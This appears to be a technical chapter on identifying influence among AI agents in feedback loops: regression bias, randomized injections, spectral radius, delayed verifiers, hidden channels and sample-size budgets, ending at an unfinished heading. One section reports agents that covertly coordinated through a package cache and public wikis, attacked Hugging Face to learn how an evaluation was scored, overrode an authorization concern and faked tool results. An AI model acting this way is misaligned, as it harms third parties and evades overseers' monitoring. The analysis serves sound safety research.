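When two agents influence each other, the correlation between their outputs combines both directions of influence. An analyst who uses ordinary regression attributes the whole correlation to whichever direction they estimate. A loop can also amplify a disturbance, so the analyst needs unbiased estimates of the gains before judging whether a pipeline is stable.

### Why regression gives the wrong answer

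Suppose agent 1 influences agent 2 with a gain of 0.5, agent 2 has no influence on agent 1, and both outputs fall in the same time bin. Each agent adds independent noise with a variance of 1:

y1 = e1

y2 = 0.5 y1 + e2

An analyst who wants the effect of agent 2 on agent 1 regresses y1 on y2. The slope is the covariance of the two signals divided by the variance of y2:

0.5 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

The true effect of y2 on y1 is zero, and more runs only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise. Regression assumes that the predictor is unrelated to the noise in the signal it predicts, but y2 contains half of e1, the noise in y1.

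The error grows as agent 2 becomes more predictable. If agent 2 added no noise of its own, the slope would be 0.5/0.25 = 2, the inverse of the gain in the other direction. Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* gives the general result that, in linear loops, the standard estimate converges to a mixture of the true link and the noise that comes back through the feedback.

Feedback can also hide a real link. Suppose each one-unit increase in a coder's output raises a reviewer's score by 0.5, and each one-unit increase in that score lowers the coder's output by 0.5. With equal noise, the two effects cancel in the covariance, and regressing either one on the other shows no influence.

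### The cure: an independent injection

Let b be the unknown effect of agent 2 on agent 1, and let the experimenter add a random injection r to agent 2's output, for instance by tossing a coin in each run. Then y1 = b y2 + e1, and taking the covariance of both sides with r gives

cov(y1, r) = b cov(y2, r) + cov(e1, r)

The coin has nothing to do with agent 1's noise, so the last term is zero and

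b = cov(y1, r) / cov(y2, r)

In the first example, the injection moves agent 2 but not agent 1, so the ratio is correctly 0. In the coder and reviewer example, a unit injection at the reviewer ends up moving the reviewer by 0.8 and the coder by −0.4, because the loop damps both changes. The ratio is −0.5, which is the reviewer's true effect on the coder.

An injection does not correct the estimate if the analyst still runs the ordinary regression. In the first example, an injection of variance 1 lowers the slope from 0.4 to 0.5/2.25 = 0.22, which is still wrong.

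The ratio needs an injection that moves agent 2 noticeably and reaches agent 1 only through agent 2's measured output. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) warns that estimators of this kind can have infinite variance in finite samples, because noise can bring the denominator close to zero. Suppose a coin flip decides whether to add or subtract one unit of prompt emphasis, and this shifts agent 2 by only 0.1 each way. With 50 runs and the noise above, that shift has a standard error of about 0.16, so even its sign is uncertain and the ratio is too unreliable to use.

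### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Control engineers have three main ways to estimate a link inside a loop. They differ in what the analyst must already know.

| Method | What it uses | What it must know about the noise | What it must know about the return link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | both agents' outputs | how the noise persists over time | nothing |
| Indirect | the injection and the receiver's output | only that it is independent of the injection | its exact gain and timing |
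| Joint input-output | the injection and both outputs | only that it is independent of the injection | nothing |

The direct method ignores the feedback and fits a model that predicts each output from earlier outputs, choosing the parameters that minimize the squared prediction error. According to Enqvist, the estimates converge to the true values if the loop contains a delay, the data vary enough, and the model can describe both the link and the noise. Under these conditions, it is also the most accurate of the three methods.

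Noise that persists between rounds can make one agent appear to influence another when it doesn't. Suppose a coder's deviations from its usual score persist, with 0.8 of each deviation remaining in the next round. The reviewer follows the coder's previous output with a gain of 0.5 and has no influence on the coder. The coder's deviations and the reviewer's own noise both have a variance of 1. Regressing the coder's output on the reviewer's previous output gives a false effect of 0.5 × 0.64/1.25 = 0.26, even though the order of the messages is known. Adding the coder's own previous output to the regression removes the false effect, because that output accounts for the persistence.

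In Enqvist's example, with 10,000 samples, a model with the right form for the link but a simplified noise model gave a biased estimate. A model that used 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs was fairly accurate without any special knowledge of the noise, but a run of five rounds is too short for that many lags.

The indirect method estimates how the receiver responds to the injection, then uses the known return link to calculate the forward link. In the loop between coder and reviewer, the coder's response to a unit injection at the reviewer is −0.4. If the coder's gain on the reviewer is known to be 0.5, the reviewer's effect on the coder is −0.4/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = −0.5. If the analyst mistakenly used a gain of 0.8, the result would be −0.59. A language model's gain is seldom known, so this method mainly suits loops in which ordinary code computes the feedback. Even then, *Neural Closed-Loop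 Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) states that convergence is guaranteed only for linear systems. In nonlinear systems, the indirect method reduces the bias from feedback but does not eliminate it.

The joint input-output method measures how both agents respond to the injection and divides one response by the other. Its simplest form is the ratio of covariances. The method usually gives noisier estimates than a correct direct fit, but that is probably acceptable for agents, because it is easier to randomize the injection reliably than to specify a language model's noise correctly.

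### Unrolling the rounds

If each agent gets a new node for each round, the graph has no loops, because every arrow runs forward in time. The analyst can then regress each output on whatever was in the context when the agent wrote it, including the agent's own earlier output.

This works only if the log contains the order of the messages. In the first example, a log showing that agent 1 wrote before agent 2 rules out any effect of agent 2 on agent 1 within that bin. Without the order, a model in which agent 2 influences agent 1 with a gain of 0.4 produces the same variances and covariance as the true model if its noise variances are 0.8 and 1.25 instead of 1 and 1. An analyst rarely knows the noise variances beforehand.

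However, a correct order does not remove persistent noise. An agent that rereads its old draft carries forward the whole text, while the regression contains only the draft's score. If an unscored design choice in the draft affects later scores, the problem from the coder example returns.

### Fitting a whole network at once

The direct method also fails when agents share a source of noise. *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* shows that, in a simple loop of two nodes, the method's estimates no longer converge to the true values when the disturbances at the nodes are correlated or the measurements are noisy. For example, two agents have correlated disturbances when they both misread the same ambiguous request.

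One remedy is to predict all the signals together and estimate how their noise is correlated. Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers (2017), in *Prediction error identification of linear dynamic networks with rank-reduced noise*, develop this joint-direct method for networks whose links are already known. They show that it gives maximum-likelihood estimates, the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. When the noise is Gaussian, no unbiased method gives estimates with smaller variance in large samples.

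Maximum likelihood can also handle loops in which some outputs are missing. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for System Identification of Networks of Dynamical Systems* (Hansson, Galvão da Mata and Andersen, 2025) proves that the method recovers the links if the wiring is known, every link has a delay, and the injections are known, varied and independent of the noise. The links must also be identifiable from the measured signals.

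They tested it on 100 random networks of three modules, two of them in a loop. With only one signal measured over 500 time steps, the fitted models predicted new data almost as well as models fitted to two signals. The optimisation converged for 94 of the 100 networks with 50 time steps and for 92 with 500. The test conditions were favourable, because the injections had about 18 times the average variance of the noise, a ratio that scored text would rarely reach.

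When Hansson and colleagues measured both signals, fitting each equation separately gave predictions similar to those from a joint fit. The separate fits took 0.64 seconds on average, compared with 132 seconds for the joint fit at 500 steps. Separate regressions are therefore the sensible place to start for a pipeline with a complete log.

### Loop gain and spectral radius

An analyst who has unbiased estimates of the gains can work out whether a disturbance dies out. Disturbances die out in the pipeline of planner, coder and reviewer because the loop gain is only 0.16.

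The stability of a network with several loops depends on the spectral radius of W, the table of gains. From one round to the next, W rescales certain patterns of outputs without otherwise changing them. The scaling factors are the eigenvalues of W, and the spectral radius is the largest of their absolute values. If it is below 1, every disturbance eventually dies out, and if it is above 1, some disturbance grows for as long as the linear model holds. For a single loop of three links, the radius is the cube root of the loop gain, here about 0.54. The pipeline is far from instability, since the reviewer's effect on the planner would have to rise from 0.4 to 2.5, with the other gains unchanged, for the radius to reach 1.

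Checking loops one at a time can miss instability. Suppose two agents each keep 0.7 of their own deviation from round to round and add 0.4 of the other's. Each agent looks stable on its own. But if both deviate by 1, each will deviate by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round, and the spectral radius is 1.1. If only one of them responded to the other, the spectral radius would be 0.7. *The Loop-Gain Matrix* (2026), which studies coupled feedback in financial markets, proves that monitoring each loop separately never overstates the gain of the whole system and generally understates it.

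Biased estimates can make a feedback loop appear where none exists. The first example has no loop, and its radius is zero. An analyst who combined the true gain of 0.5 with the false one of 0.4 would report a loop gain of 0.2 and a radius of 0.45.

Disturbances can grow even when the spectral radius is small. A one-way chain with two gains of 3 multiplies a disturbance by nine by the time it leaves the last agent, yet its radius is zero because no agent's output feeds back to an earlier agent. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses the radius as a global indicator of whether false claims spread through a group of agents. For a pipeline that acts on its first output, the initial amplification may matter more.

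### Contagion Networks

*Contagion Networks* estimated a spectral radius for groups of three agents, but this is a different quantity from the spectral radius of W. Each agent had weights on five reasoning strategies, such as working step by step or arguing from evidence. It answered each task twice, drawing strategies according to those weights, and another agent picked the better answer. A fixed rule then multiplied the winning strategy's weight by 1.08 and the losing strategy's by 0.96.

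The contagion coefficient from agent j to agent i is the distance that i's weights moved during 20 rounds of evaluation by j, divided by the length of i's original weight vector. The paper puts the six coefficients in a matrix with 1 in every diagonal entry and calculates its spectral radius. Over four repetitions, the radius averaged 1.391 for three copies of DeepSeek-chat and 1.296 for a group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are well behind the 2026 frontier. The paper interprets a radius substantially above 1 as a cascade, in which the agents amplify each other's preferences.

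That result is almost automatic because, when every diagonal entry is 1, positive coefficients between all the agents push the radius above 1, however small they are. The paper acknowledges this and recommends removing the diagonal before comparing the radius with 1. Doing so lowers the two values to 0.391 and 0.296, both well below 1, but the paper maintains that its classification of the groups does not change.

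The coefficients are also distances, not gains. A value of 0.2 could mean that agent i moved towards j's preference or away from it, so multiplying coefficients around a loop does not show whether a preference reinforces itself.

Random evaluators produced similar movement. When coin flips replaced the evaluators, the average coefficient was 0.169, compared with 0.149 for real evaluators in the mixed group. The corresponding figures in a comparison with the DeepSeek group were 0.134 and 0.202, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The paper argues that the radius still separates real evaluators from random ones, because coin flips gave a radius of about 1.19. That radius is hard to reconcile with an average coefficient of 0.169, since six equal coefficients of that size would give 1.34.

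The neutral-prompt control used the mixed group. In the main experiment, the prompts told GPT-4o to prefer structured answers and Claude to prefer evidence, while DeepSeek had a neutral prompt. Giving all three the neutral prompt raised the average coefficient from 0.151 to 0.247 and the radius from 1.299 to 1.498. So the weights moved even when no prompt specified a preference, and in this comparison they moved further. *Contagion Networks* attributes this to tendencies that the models share, and suggests that distinct roles protect against cascades.

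The control had only one repetition, and the large coefficients could have another explanation. Evaluators that consistently favour the same strategy will move the weights further than evaluators whose verdicts partly cancel out. Three models that already favour evidence would therefore produce large coefficients even if none of them passed a preference on to another.

In the most direct test, all three DeepSeek agents evaluated each other for 20 rounds. The diversity of their strategies, measured as entropy, fell by 0.9% to 1.6%. This was a single run, and a drop that small is weak evidence of a cascade.

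### Corrections that arrive late

Loops can also become unstable because of delay. A verifier that takes several rounds to check a claim sends its correction to an agent that may have changed its mind in the meantime. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a network of agents whose errors respond to each other and to such corrections. If influence between agents is symmetric and every agent receives the same correction, the network splits into independent patterns of error, each of which follows

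x(t+1) = a x(t) − k x(t−d)

Here x is the size of the error, k is the correction gain and d is the delay in rounds. The factor a is the share of the error that would remain after one round without the verifier. Slow modes are error patterns for which a is close to 1, meaning the agents hardly correct them among themselves.

With a = 1, a delay of two rounds and a correction gain of 0.8, an error that has been 1 for some time becomes 0.2, −0.6, −1.4, −1.56, −1.08, 0.04, 1.29 and 2.15 over the next eight rounds. Each swing is larger than the last because the verifier is still responding to old outputs, so it keeps correcting downward after the error has fallen below zero.

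At the limit of stability, the swings neither grow nor shrink. Substituting x(t) = e^{iθt} with a = 1 gives

e^{iθ} − 1 = −k e^{−idθ}

The two sides match in direction first when θ = π/(2d+1), and matching their sizes gives k = 2 sin(θ/2). The largest stable correction gain is therefore

k_max = 2 sin(π/(4d+2))

| Delay in rounds | Largest stable correction gain | Length of one full swing at the limit |
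|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 rounds |

The error dies out only if the correction stays below the limit. The last column shows why short experiments can mislead, since a five-round run with a two-round delay would end halfway through the first swing.

If messages between agents are delayed as much as the corrections, the two gains add, and their sum must stay below the same limit. One-way loops, such as planner to coder to reviewer and back to planner, have complex eigenvalues, so the formulas do not apply to them and they need a separate calculation.

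### What the experiments with language models found

Itkin revised the paper in September 2026 after finding that the delays in the archived experiments were mislabelled. Runs labelled 1 and 6 had delays of 0 and 5.

In one experiment, three agents estimated numerical answers to eight questions over 22 recorded states, with three runs per question. Code outside the agents calculated a corrected estimate from the true answer, and the agents were prompted to follow it. The correction gain was 0.5, which should be stable with no delay (the limit is 2) but unstable with a delay of five.

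In five of the six models, including Qwen3.6-35B, Phi-4 and Gemma-4-12B, errors varied more over time at the longer delay for all eight questions. For Qwen3.6-35B, the variation was nearly five times as large. In those five models, 96% to 100% of delayed runs overshot the truth in both directions, compared with at most 4% of runs without delay. The sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, showed a weaker difference (p = 0.07).

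This comparison is exploratory because the original plan was to analyse only runs in which the estimates moved enough, which left no undelayed runs for two of the five models. More importantly, the experimenter wrote the correction rule, so the result shows that agents can pass on a delayed signal from code, but not that an ordinary verifier, which writes comments in words, behaves like the equation.

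A larger study tested that kind of verification on 400 factual questions, half from the benchmark PsiloQA and half from TruthfulQA, using a model served under the name qwen3.8. Three agents exchanged answers over 48 recorded states while reading four fixed wrong answers. Another call to the same model checked the agents' answers against evidence, with a delay of 0 or 5. The planned measure was how much the share of wrong agents varied over the last 24 states.

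The study could not determine whether delay increased or decreased that variation, because agents often declined to answer and an abstention is neither right nor wrong. Depending on the values assumed for the missing answers, the average change could be anywhere from −0.211 to +0.213 on PsiloQA and from −0.142 to +0.134 on TruthfulQA. A later analysis found that the abstention rate on TruthfulQA was 1.2 percentage points lower with the longer delay, but it did not establish any change in how much errors varied.

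Factual answers may also be a poor place to look for this kind of instability, because a correct answer cannot overshoot the truth the way a numerical estimate can. Itkin notes that errors may still oscillate even when they cannot go below zero, if something keeps pushing the agents towards falsehood, as the four wrong answers might.

An independent injection would be a sharper test. The experimenter could shift one agent's numerical estimate at random, measure how strongly the verifier's comments pull it back and after how many rounds, and calculate the limit before lengthening the delay. If the measured gain were 0.5, for example, the equation predicts that errors in a slow mode would die out at a delay of two rounds and grow at a delay of five.

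## Hidden agents, shared models and unlogged channels

An influence graph can be wrong because something that affects the agents is missing from the log. This might be another agent, such as a summariser that the framework runs in the background, or a source that several agents read, such as a memory store or a web page. The agents might also run on the same base model and make the same mistakes without exchanging anything.

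### What each leaves in the log

Suppose a coder and a tester each get a score in every round, with a variance of 1 and no carry-over between rounds. The coder's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the tester's score one round later. Any of the following could produce that log:

- The tester reads the coder's message and follows it with a gain of 0.5.
- An unlogged summariser reads the coder's output, and the tester reads the summary in the next round.
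- Both agents read a web page that changes every round, and the tester reads each version one round after the coder.
- The agents exchange nothing, but they run on the same model and handle the same requirements, the tester one round later, so they misread the same ones.

If the scores are Gaussian, all four cases can have identical variances and covariances at every delay. A longer log would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5.

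Other timings are more informative. A relay through an unlogged agent often adds a round or more, which appears as a higher power of d in a dynamical structure function. A note in a store takes effect when an agent opens it, so the delay varies. If two agents read a new page in the same round, neither agent's past helps to predict the other, but their residuals (prediction errors) are correlated. A shared model can also produce correlated residuals, so they don't show whether the page or the model is responsible.

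Repeated runs of the same task can help narrow down why two agents' scores are correlated. The analyst pairs the coder's scores from one run with the tester's from another, so nothing that happened within a single run can connect them. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 within runs and 0.3 across them. The extra 0.2 must come from something within the run, such as a message or a store that starts each run empty. The 0.3 could come from the shared model, but it may also include influence, because a coder that makes the same mistake in every run also passes it on in every run.

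### What an injection settles

If the experimenter randomly varies the coder's output and the tester's score changes in response, the coder influences the tester, either directly or through an unlogged agent or channel. If the score never changes in response, the correlation between the coder and the tester has another source.

| Source of the correlation | Does changing the coder move the tester? | What would remove the correlation |
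|---|---|---|
| Direct message | yes | blocking the message |
| Unlogged agent that relays the coder's output | yes | blocking the unlogged agent |
| Web page that both read | no | giving each agent a fixed copy |
| Shared base model | no | moving one agent to a model that makes different mistakes |

The last remedy may only weaken the correlation, since models trained on similar text can share mistakes.

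The injection has to change everything the coder sends out. Rewriting only its message leaves its file writes and web requests unchanged, and one of those may be the hidden channel. Changing what the coder reads and letting it produce everything afresh is safer, provided no other agent reads the changed text. A null result also has limited precision. With 50 runs in each condition and scores with a variance of 1, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.2, so a test with a one-unit injection could easily fail to detect a gain of 0.1.

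### Tyloo's reconstruction of hidden leaders

An analyst who cannot inject anything can sometimes detect a hidden agent because it responds to the logged ones, and its response reaches them a round later. Tyloo (2026), in *Network Reconstruction in Consensus Algorithms with Hidden Agents*, works this out for a linear model in which the logged agents are followers and the hidden ones are leaders. Each follower moves part of the way towards the agents it listens to, plus independent noise. The leaders have no noise, and an extra factor can pull them back towards zero. With x_o for the observed followers and x_h for the hidden leaders, the model is

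x_o(t+1) = B x_o(t) + C x_h(t) + noise

x_h(t+1) = D x_o(t) + E x_h(t)

B holds the influence among followers, C the influence of leaders on followers, D the influence of followers on leaders, and E the leaders' memory and their influence on each other. Substituting the second equation into the first again and again removes the hidden leaders:

x_o(t+1) = B x_o(t) + CD x_o(t−1) + CED x_o(t−2) + CE²D x_o(t−3) + … + noise

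This expansion is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the followers from their own past. If the leaders have short memories, E is small and the later terms shrink quickly. Tyloo drops the terms after CED and estimates B, CD and CED by least squares.

With one hidden leader, the remaining weights can be calculated from the rule that each follower's weights add up to one. Suppose the fit gives the first of two followers weights of 0.7 on itself and 0.1 on the other. The missing 0.2 is the leader's influence on it. If the first row of CD is 0.10 and 0.06, dividing by 0.2 gives the two followers' influence on the leader, 0.5 and 0.3. If the same row of CED is 0.010 and 0.006, dividing it by the row of CD gives an E of 0.1, and dropping the next term changes the result by only about 0.001.

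Tyloo tested the method on a simulated network of nine followers and one hidden leader over 500,000 time steps. The method accurately recovered the links among the followers and those to and from the leader. It estimated E as −0.371, while the true value was −0.435. The error in all the estimates grew as E moved away from zero, but those of C and D stayed fairly accurate even when E was close to one.

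Handling several hidden leaders requires additional assumptions, because different sets of C, D and E can give the same products CD and CED. Tyloo assumes that each leader and follower influence each other equally, and that no two leaders share a follower. A simulation with ten followers and four hidden leaders met both conditions and used a million time steps.

A pipeline would rarely meet these conditions. An orchestrator and a memory store, for instance, would probably share most of their followers. Language models cause problems even with one hidden agent. An agent that rereads the whole conversation responds directly to messages from two rounds ago, which produces terms in the same place as CD. A hidden anchor takes up some of an agent's weight, as a leader would, but adds nothing to CD because it responds to nobody. An unlogged language model would also make random choices, which Tyloo's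 leaders do not, and these would affect all its readers at once. A five-round run also supplies only two usable steps for this fit, so matching the amount of data in the smaller simulation would take about 250,000 runs.

### Communication graphs from outputs alone

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CIA*, inferred communication graphs from the text of agents' outputs, without seeing any record of who sent what to whom. They present this as a privacy risk, because a well-designed graph is valuable and an attacker could use it to choose which agents to target. Their method embeds each agent's output and links two agents if their embeddings are similar enough. They take each link's direction from the order of the outputs, which works only because the graphs have no cycles.

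Raw similarity would produce many false links, because agents with the same base model and task write similar text whether or not they communicate. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one encoder to capture what all the outputs share and another to capture the rest. They also used GPT-5's predictions of the most likely links as rough training labels. The average AUROC was 0.87, and the best was 0.99.

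That accuracy is good for a method that uses only text, but the test conditions made linked agents' outputs more alike, so scores would probably be lower on ordinary outputs. The test also used declared links, so a high score shows that an agent's output resembles what it received, not that the message changed its decision.

Removing what all the outputs share should correct for a shared model better than for a shared store. If every agent reads the same page, the encoder can remove the page's content. If only two agents in ten read it, their extra similarity would look like a link between them.

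### The message board in OpenAI's package manager

The OpenAI agents that used a package cache as a message board in 2026 were meant to work separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and installed software through Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosted internally. Many used the same Artifactory credentials. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own.

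OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an Artifactory outage in early July did not know the activity's significance. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which also erased the board. On July 8, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym created a new board, this time by writing messages as directory names.

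In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by July 13. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to find out how the evaluation scored their answers. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

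There is good evidence that messages changed what agents did. One agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers.

It is harder to say how much of the behaviour came from the board, because being stuck on an impossible task made an agent more likely both to find the board and to look for ways to cheat. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that agents probably had to be exploring ways to cheat before they could discover the board, so they may have been unusually open to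 what they read there. Comparing agents on the board with agents that never found it would therefore overstate its influence.

Agents that share a model may also have the same idea independently, which makes influence harder to identify. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox, a directory where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, another agent did the same. An analysis based on timing could easily conclude that the first influenced the second. But the second agent described mailboxes as a new convention in its reasoning, and both agents were reacting to an overcrowded board. Wijk and colleagues believe that the second agent invented the idea independently. Hours later, a different agent inspected an existing mailbox and explicitly copied it. The agent that started the main board made the opposite mistake. It apparently believed that the others had discovered messaging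 at the same time, when many were responding to its messages.

Wijk and colleagues had unusually rich data, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. They traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them. But the record was incomplete, because some agents communicated elsewhere and container resets erased some activity. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked as small tests, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. They had a language model judge from the log how much each message changed the reader's actions. They could not compare those actions with and without the message, because that required replaying the transcript and they could not query the main model.

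### What identification could have shown

Nobody is known to have applied system identification to these agents, so what follows is inference from how the methods work.

Estimating every direct link would have been infeasible, because 1,200 agents have more than 1.4 million possible direct links. Treating Artifactory as a node reduces the number to 2,400 links, one for each agent's writes and one for its reads. This requires a log that records which agent made each request. Credentials alone would not have identified the agent, because many agents shared them.

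The analyst would also need a baseline for how similarly the agents behave when they cannot communicate. One OpenAI agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face credential on May 13 while looking for a missing file, so the model could evidently behave similarly without a coordinated attack. Staggering the agents' starting times would help distinguish a shared model from a shared channel, because a shared model should make agents do the same thing at the same stage of their own runs, whereas a shared channel should make them do it at the same clock time. OpenAI launched agents in several batches, and hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face around midday on July 11, which points to a shared channel. But other events can also affect many agents at once, as waves of container resets did that week.

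Randomised isolation would give a clearer answer. The experimenter would assign agents to groups at random, let some groups share a package server, and give every agent in the other groups its own. Impossible tasks would be about equally common in both conditions, which removes the selection problem that Anderson raises. The test would need many small groups, because a single post can redirect everyone on a board. For the same reason, 600 agents on one server amount to little more than one observation. The test would also need to run without any route to the internet.

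This design works even if nobody knows beforehand that a package manager can carry messages. It shows whether sharing the server changes behaviour, but not which agents influence which. To find that out, the experimenter could hide each post from a random half of its readers and compare what the two halves do next.

The experimenter can also test isolation without running any agents, by writing a random string to each shared service from one sandbox and looking for it from another. Finding the string would prove that the sandboxes are not isolated.

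Reading the agents' reasoning would probably have been enough to detect the problem. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, but later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. System identification would have been more useful for measuring how much the board changed the agents' behaviour.

Logging a company's own servers does not cover every channel between agents. Anderson describes instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 that coordinated across evaluation runs through public code repositories. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (September 2026), Willison reported that agents working on a web research benchmark had exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks by editing public wikis. A developer can log every page its own agents read or edit, though it cannot log everything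 that happens on a public wiki.

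## How much data the methods need

Tyloo's simulated networks ran for 500,000 steps or more, and no pipeline of language models will run that long. The amount of data needed depends first on how many gains there are to estimate. If each of n agents may respond to the last k outputs of every agent, including itself, there are n²k gains.

Ten agents and two lags (k = 2) give 200 gains, or 20 in each agent's equation. A run that records the starting scores and five further rounds supplies four usable rows per equation, because the first two scores serve as history. Five runs give 20 rows for 20 unknowns, the minimum needed to fit them. The fit then passes through every point, including the noise, and leaves no residuals for estimating its errors. An anchor requires a constant for each agent, which adds a 21st unknown to each equation and makes a sixth run necessary.

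Useful accuracy costs far more. If the agents' past scores vary independently of each other, and by as much as the noise, the standard error of a gain is about

1/√(rows − unknowns − 1)

An 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 at the 5% significance level requires a standard error of about 0.036 or less. That takes 806 rows, or 202 runs.

### How agreement ruins the data

More rows help only if they differ enough to provide persistent excitation, which Sekercioglu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology Identification of Dynamical Signed Graphs*, define formally. For agents that update in rounds, the definition requires a window length and a positive number μ such that, in every window of that length,

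Σ x(t) x(t)ᵀ ≥ μI

Here x(t) lists the agents' scores in round t. For every weighted combination of the scores whose squared weights add up to one, the sum of its squared values over the window must be at least μ, so no combination can stay at zero throughout the window. With many short runs, the analyst can include the rounds from all of them in the sum.

Two agents that always give the same score break this condition, because the first score minus the second is always zero. Their columns in the regression are identical, so the data determine the sum of their two gains but neither gain alone. If two sources are highly correlated but not identical, the regression needs more rows, about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 times as many at 0.99.

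Deliberating agents often converge, so later rounds tend to be less informative. *Inferring topologies via driving-based generalized synchronization of two-layer networks* (2015) reports earlier findings that complete synchronisation makes a network's links impossible to identify, while partial synchronisation hides some of them. Networks of identical nodes are especially prone to this. Agents that share a model and similar prompts are nearly identical, so giving them different models or roles may help. The paper also recommends checking for synchronisation directly instead of trying to verify the mathematical condition.

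An experimenter can also stop the agents from agreeing. *Active Sensing of Social Networks* (Wai, Scaglione and Leshem, 2016) shows that, under the DeGroot rule, final opinions reveal nothing about the network if everyone agrees, but become informative if some agents never change their minds. The experimenter gives these stubborn agents new opinions in each discussion and records the final opinions of the others. The method needs at least as many discussions as stubborn agents, and the experimenter must know which agents listen to each stubborn one. Because it uses only final opinions, it recovers only the relative weights an agent puts on others. Sekercioglu and colleagues instead design an input that keeps the agents from settling while the estimates are wrong and fades as the estimates improve, so the agents can still agree at the end.

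### Many short runs or one long one

Restarting the pipeline is simpler. Suppose two agents start 0.6 apart and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other in every round. The gap halves each time, to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075. The information a run gives about their influence depends on the sum of the squared gaps, and without noise the first gap contributes three quarters of the total for an endless run. Five runs of four rounds, each starting with the agents 0.6 apart, therefore give almost five times as much information as one run of 20 rounds. Noise that keeps the agents apart would reduce this advantage.

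*Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) analyses the choice between a few long runs and many short ones for linear regression with p unknowns, m independent runs and T rows per run. Once m is somewhat larger than p, the worst-case prediction error shrinks in proportion to p/(mT), as if every row were independent. With fewer runs, it can be as large as p²/(m²T), up to constant factors. For 20 unknowns and 400 rows, one long run could therefore give 20 times the error of 100 runs of four rows. This comparison is partly unfair to the long run, because each model is tested over a period as long as its training runs, which is 400 rows for the long run and four for the short ones. For forecasts a few rounds ahead, the two rates are nearly the same.

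Their result requires runs that vary enough in every direction, which restarting from the same prompt may not provide. *Adversarial Generation of Informative Trajectories for Dynamics System Identification* (2020) found that 35 robot-arm movements of 16 seconds each produced a better model than one movement of the same total length, 560 seconds. But the researchers had selected the 35 from 1,800 candidates for how informative they were. The equivalent for agents is to vary the starting opinions, tasks or injections.

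Even with well-chosen runs, precision improves slowly as runs are added. In *Learning the Dynamics of Autonomous Linear Systems From Multiple Trajectories*, Xin, Chiu and Sundaram (2022) prove that if the starting states average zero, the error from N short runs falls as 1/√N for both stable and unstable systems, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Short runs also cannot show effects that develop slowly, such as the swings that a delayed verifier may cause.

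### A budget for detecting a gain of 0.1

Suppose an experimenter raises the planner's output by one unit in half of the runs and compares the coder's next score with its score in control runs. The gain is 0.1, and the coder's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 from noise. For 80% power at the 5% level, each arm of the experiment needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / 0.1² ≈ 142 runs

Doubling the injection doubles the expected difference and cuts the requirement to 36 runs per arm, provided the response stays linear. This is usually the easiest improvement to make. Running each task once with the injection and once without also reduces the number of runs. If differences between tasks cause half of the variance, this matched design takes 71 pairs at the original injection size, which is half as many runs as the unmatched design.

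Testing more links requires more runs. Five agents have 20 possible links, so testing each at the 5% level would produce one false link on average if no agent influenced another. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20, which replaces 1.96 with 3.02 in the formula and raises the requirement to about 269 runs per arm. One injection arm for each agent and a shared control arm make six arms, for a total of 6 × 269 = 1,614 runs.

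The experimenter can reduce this total in two ways. The first is to enlarge the control arm, since every comparison uses it. With 436 control runs and 195 runs for each injection, the total falls to 1,411 at the same power. The second, which saves many more runs, is to toss a separate coin for each agent in every run to decide whether it receives the injection. About 538 runs are then enough for all 20 links, because each agent receives the injection in about half of them. The regression must include all five coin tosses, and the effects must be additive, which they would not be for a coder that acts only when two advisers agree.

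Typical experiments are much smaller. According to *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), 30 simulation runs and 30 comparison samples give 80% power at the 1% significance level only for differences of about 0.91 standard deviations or more. In the example above, that minimum would be a gain of 0.27. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared ten pairs of agent configurations on about 100 forecasts and found no significant difference after a Bonferroni correction.

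Yes-or-no outcomes need even more runs. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in adoption of a false claim takes about 385 runs per arm. Scoring several items per run can lower this number. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) estimated 70% to 99% power to detect shifts of 10 percentage points with 50 runs per condition and about ten functions to score in each run.

### What counts as a separate run

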